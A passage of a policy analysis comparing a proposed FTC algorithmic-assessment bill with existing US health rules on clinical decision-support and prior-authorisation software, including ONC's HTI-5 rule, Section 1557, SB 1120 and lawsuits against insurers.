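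ONC first proposed to remove 34 of its 60 certification criteria. The final rule of 26 October 2026 removes 14 and revises seven, according to *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026), but it still drops the duties on predictive tools. Developers will no longer have to disclose the 31 facts, manage the tools' risks or keep either kind of record up to date, according to *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026). The Government Accountability Office, which reports to Congress on major rules, confirms in *Department of Health and Human Services* that the rule takes effect on 28 December.

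Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an essay on a healthcare blog, summarises ONC's three reasons: clinicians rarely opened the disclosures while treating patients, compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the nondiscrimination rule. The department's estimate of $1.55 billion in savings covers every change in the rule, not only this one.

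Most people who commented on the proposal opposed this change. Some replied that the disclosures were mainly for the hospital staff who buy software and check its safety, not for a doctor on a night shift. This answers the first reason well, since a purchasing committee needs to read the document only once. The third reason is also weaker than it looks. Many decision-support tools are exempt from FDA review, and ONC itself said in *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) that the disclosures could help clinicians comply with the nondiscrimination rule. Hospitals will still have to comply with that rule, but without the information in the disclosures.

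The bill would not fill this gap, because a vendor would report such facts to the FTC, and its customers could see only the few that reach the public repository. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 facts into their purchase contracts, which would give them more information than the bill would.

### The nondiscrimination rule

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. The health department's rule under Section 1557 includes a section on "patient care decision support tools", 45 CFR 92.210 (eCFR, *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities*, 2024). It applies to hospitals, other providers and health insurers, according to Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions*. It covers nonprofit and public hospitals that the bill would probably not cover, but not vendors that only sell them software.

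The rule forbids discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through the use of such tools. It also requires "reasonable efforts" to identify tools with inputs that measure any of those characteristics, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. Most medical models use age, so these duties would cover many tools. But an insurer whose prior-authorisation system used only the diagnosis, the treatment and its price would have no specific duty to look for racial gaps, even if the system approved 85% of white patients' requests and 70% of Black patients'. The insurer might still breach the general prohibition, but the health department has moved away from treating unintended differences as discrimination.

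If the insurer had information about race, section 4(a)(4)(E) of the bill would require it to compare its system's performance across racial groups, regardless of which inputs the system used. The existing health rule is stronger in another way, because it forbids discrimination.

### What an insurer and its vendor must do now

Suppose the insurer in the earlier example buys its prior-authorisation software from a vendor and receives 100,000 requests a year. Its staff would see 20,000 of them and refuse 8,000. The insurer's legal obligations depend mostly on which insurance the patient has.

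A Medicare Advantage insurer must follow Medicare's own coverage criteria where they are complete, and must consider the patient's medical history and her doctor's recommendations. A physician or other professional with relevant expertise must review a request for coverage before the insurer refuses it as medically unnecessary. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, told insurers in February 2024 that an algorithm may assist with these decisions, but that they must be based on the patient's circumstances rather than on a pattern in a larger dataset. For example, if software predicts that a patient will need 17 days in a nursing home, the insurer cannot stop paying on day 17 because of the prediction alone. CMS later proposed a rule specifically for AI, but decided in April 2025 not to adopt it.

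For plans that California regulates, SB 1120 adds rules about the software itself. The tool must use the patient's own clinical information and may not rely solely on data about groups. Only a licensed clinician, not the tool, may "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. The insurer must periodically review the tool's performance and results, describe its use in written policies and let the state inspect it. These duties apply even if a contractor runs the software. Sending 20,000 requests to staff does delay them, but a court would probably not count ordinary review within the legal deadlines as a delay of care.

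SB 1120 does not cover Medicare Advantage plans or, generally, health plans in which employers pay workers' claims themselves, because states have little power to regulate either. Federal benefits law entitles workers in these employer plans to an explanation when a claim is refused and a fresh review if they appeal, but it has no specific rules about algorithms.

The vendor has almost no duties of its own under these rules. The FDA does not review its product, the certification rule applies only if the product comes with certified records software, and the other rules hold the insurer responsible. An insurer can demand test results by contract, but a small insurer may have little bargaining power.

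### What is known about these systems, and what people allege

The best-known lawsuit concerns nH Predict, software that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. In November 2023 the families of two deceased Medicare Advantage members sued UnitedHealth, alleging that the company used these estimates to override doctors and cut off payment. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims because Medicare law displaces them, but let the claims for breach of contract and breach of good faith continue. He did not rule on how the company used the software.

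The complaint alleges that the error rate is over 90%, based on how often refusals are reversed on appeal, and that about 0.2% of patients appeal. At those rates, 100,000 refusals would lead to about 200 appeals and 180 reversals, and nobody would re-examine the other 99,800. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so 90% is a poor estimate of how many refusals were wrong, but it also doesn't show that the refusals nobody appealed were right.

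A second lawsuit accuses Cigna of letting its doctors reject claims in batches after software compared treatments with approved diagnoses. ProPublica had reported that the doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim. Cigna disputes this account and says the process is simple sorting, not AI. Whether it is AI would not matter under the bill, which covers any computation that serves as a basis for the decision. If the allegation is true, it also shows the weakness of a rule that only requires a clinician to make the refusal.

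The federal Medicare agency, CMS, is testing AI-assisted prior authorisation in six states through a pilot called WISeR, and pays the vendors partly from the savings on refused care. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the pilot's records and released a second set in October 2026. Nonalgorithmic reports that CMS sent compliance demands to four of the six vendors in the first three months, over late decisions, apparently inaccurate refusals and an unfinished website for doctors. In Texas the software approved 62% of requests, and the approval rate rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the rest.

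Clinicians approved 22 of every 38 requests that the software did not approve, or 58%. The software had passed those 22 requests on for review rather than refusing them, but its initial result was a poor predictor of the final decision, and those patients waited for an approval that others got at once. An assessment of the software alone would not show how much depended on the clinicians, which is a good argument for the bill's focus on the whole process.

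### Additions and duplications

The next table compares the bill with the rules on prior authorisation, assuming that the FTC could regulate the insurer.

| The bill's requirement | Nearest existing duty | What the bill would add |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with the earlier procedure, 4(a)(1) | None | A record of known faults in the old process |
| Testing in use, 4(a)(4)(C) and (D) | California's periodic review | A nationwide duty, and a comparison with earlier tests |
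| Comparison of groups, 4(a)(4)(E) | The section 1557 rule | An actual measurement, whatever the tool's inputs |
| Study of notice and appeals, 4(a)(8) | Existing rights to reasons and appeals | Very little |
| Attempt at a remedy, 3(b)(1)(H) | The section 1557 rule | Harms that have nothing to do with discrimination |
| Yearly summary report, 3(b)(1)(D) | Published approval and refusal rates in some programmes | Test results, sent to the FTC |
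| Public repository entry, 6(b) | The same published rates | Notice that software is involved |
| The vendor's own assessment, 3(b)(1)(A)(i) | None | A direct duty on the vendor |

The published rates come from a CMS rule that requires Medicare Advantage insurers and several other kinds of plan to report each year what share of requests they approved, refused and approved on appeal. The first reports were due in March 2026. The rule does not require plans to separate the software's decisions from the staff's or to break the figures down by race or disability. The bill's summary report would include some of the same information in a different format for a different agency. The FTC could avoid most of that duplication by accepting the CMS figures and requesting only the information they don't include.

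Comparing a new system with the earlier procedure would be useful because prior authorisation had problems before anyone called it AI. In 2022 the health department's inspector general found that 13% of a sample of requests refused by large Medicare Advantage insurers met Medicare's coverage rules. An insurer replacing that kind of process would have to record such a finding, which would provide a baseline for judging the new system.

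Testing in use could help the insurer estimate how many of its refusals were wrong, including those that patients never appealed. The insurer could draw 500 of its 8,000 refusals at random and have doctors review them again without seeing the first decision. If the doctors disagreed with 60, or 12%, about 960 of the year's refusals were probably wrong. This would cost far less than reviewing all 8,000. The bill doesn't prescribe such a test, but the FTC could prescribe one for this category of decision under section 3(b)(2)(B).

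### How the FTC would work with health regulators

The U.S. Senate text has no exemption for companies already regulated by a health agency. A vendor with FDA clearance for its imaging software would still have to assess the software if the bill covered it, and a Medicare Advantage insurer could not satisfy the bill by showing that it complies with CMS rules. The only allowance is an indirect one in Section 3(b)(2)(A)(vi), which would have the FTC consider that existing privacy rules "may inhibit" a company from storing or sharing information, which would include medical records.

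Section 8(c) would require the FTC to negotiate agreements with other federal agencies, "as needed", on sharing information and enforcing the law. Each agreement would have to set out how the agencies decide which of them files a case and how that agency notifies the other beforehand, where feasible. If the insurer's system wrongly refused Medicare patients, for example, the FTC might have evidence that the insurer hadn't done a required assessment, while CMS had evidence that it broke coverage rules. An agreement could let CMS act first and receive the FTC's files. The insurer's duties under the bill and under Medicare rules would remain separate, and the FTC could decide whether an agreement was needed.

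Section 10 sets a broader and vaguer duty to coordinate with federal and state regulators. The FTC could use it to agree on a common form with California's insurance regulators, so that one review of a tool's performance served both. The bill does not itself let one filing count for another. The FTC might be able to allow this through its power under section 4(a) to adapt the requirements to each company, but this is an inference, and the bill would be clearer if it stated this explicitly.

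### A health regulator or one rule for every sector

A health regulator would know more than the FTC about what to test. The FTC would need outside expertise to decide which definition of sepsis a vendor must use, or whether a refused scan was medically necessary. A health regulator could also reach more hospitals. Nearly all of them take Medicare patients, so CMS could make an assessment a condition of payment for a charity hospital as easily as for a commercial chain. The FDA can also keep an unsafe product off the market, which reporting to the FTC would not do.

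The argument for a single rule is that each health regulator covers only part of the system. The FDA has authority over devices, ONC over certified records, CMS over the plans it pays for, and the states over their own insurers. A vendor can sell a prior-authorisation system to all of these plans without having to test it for any of the agencies. Under a cross-sector rule, a company that sells the same score for predicting unpaid bills to hospitals and landlords could assess it just once. The rule would also be harder to remove piece by piece, because the bill's basic duties would be in a statute that only Congress could repeal. ONC ended its disclosure duties by regulation within three years of creating them.

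That last advantage is limited, because an unwilling FTC could write weak rules even under a strong statute. On balance, Congress would do better to set the duties once for every sector and give the medical part to the health department, which would choose the measures and apply the duties to hospitals through Medicare. Section 8(c) could support this arrangement for companies under the FTC's jurisdiction, but Congress would need to add a provision to cover charity hospitals.
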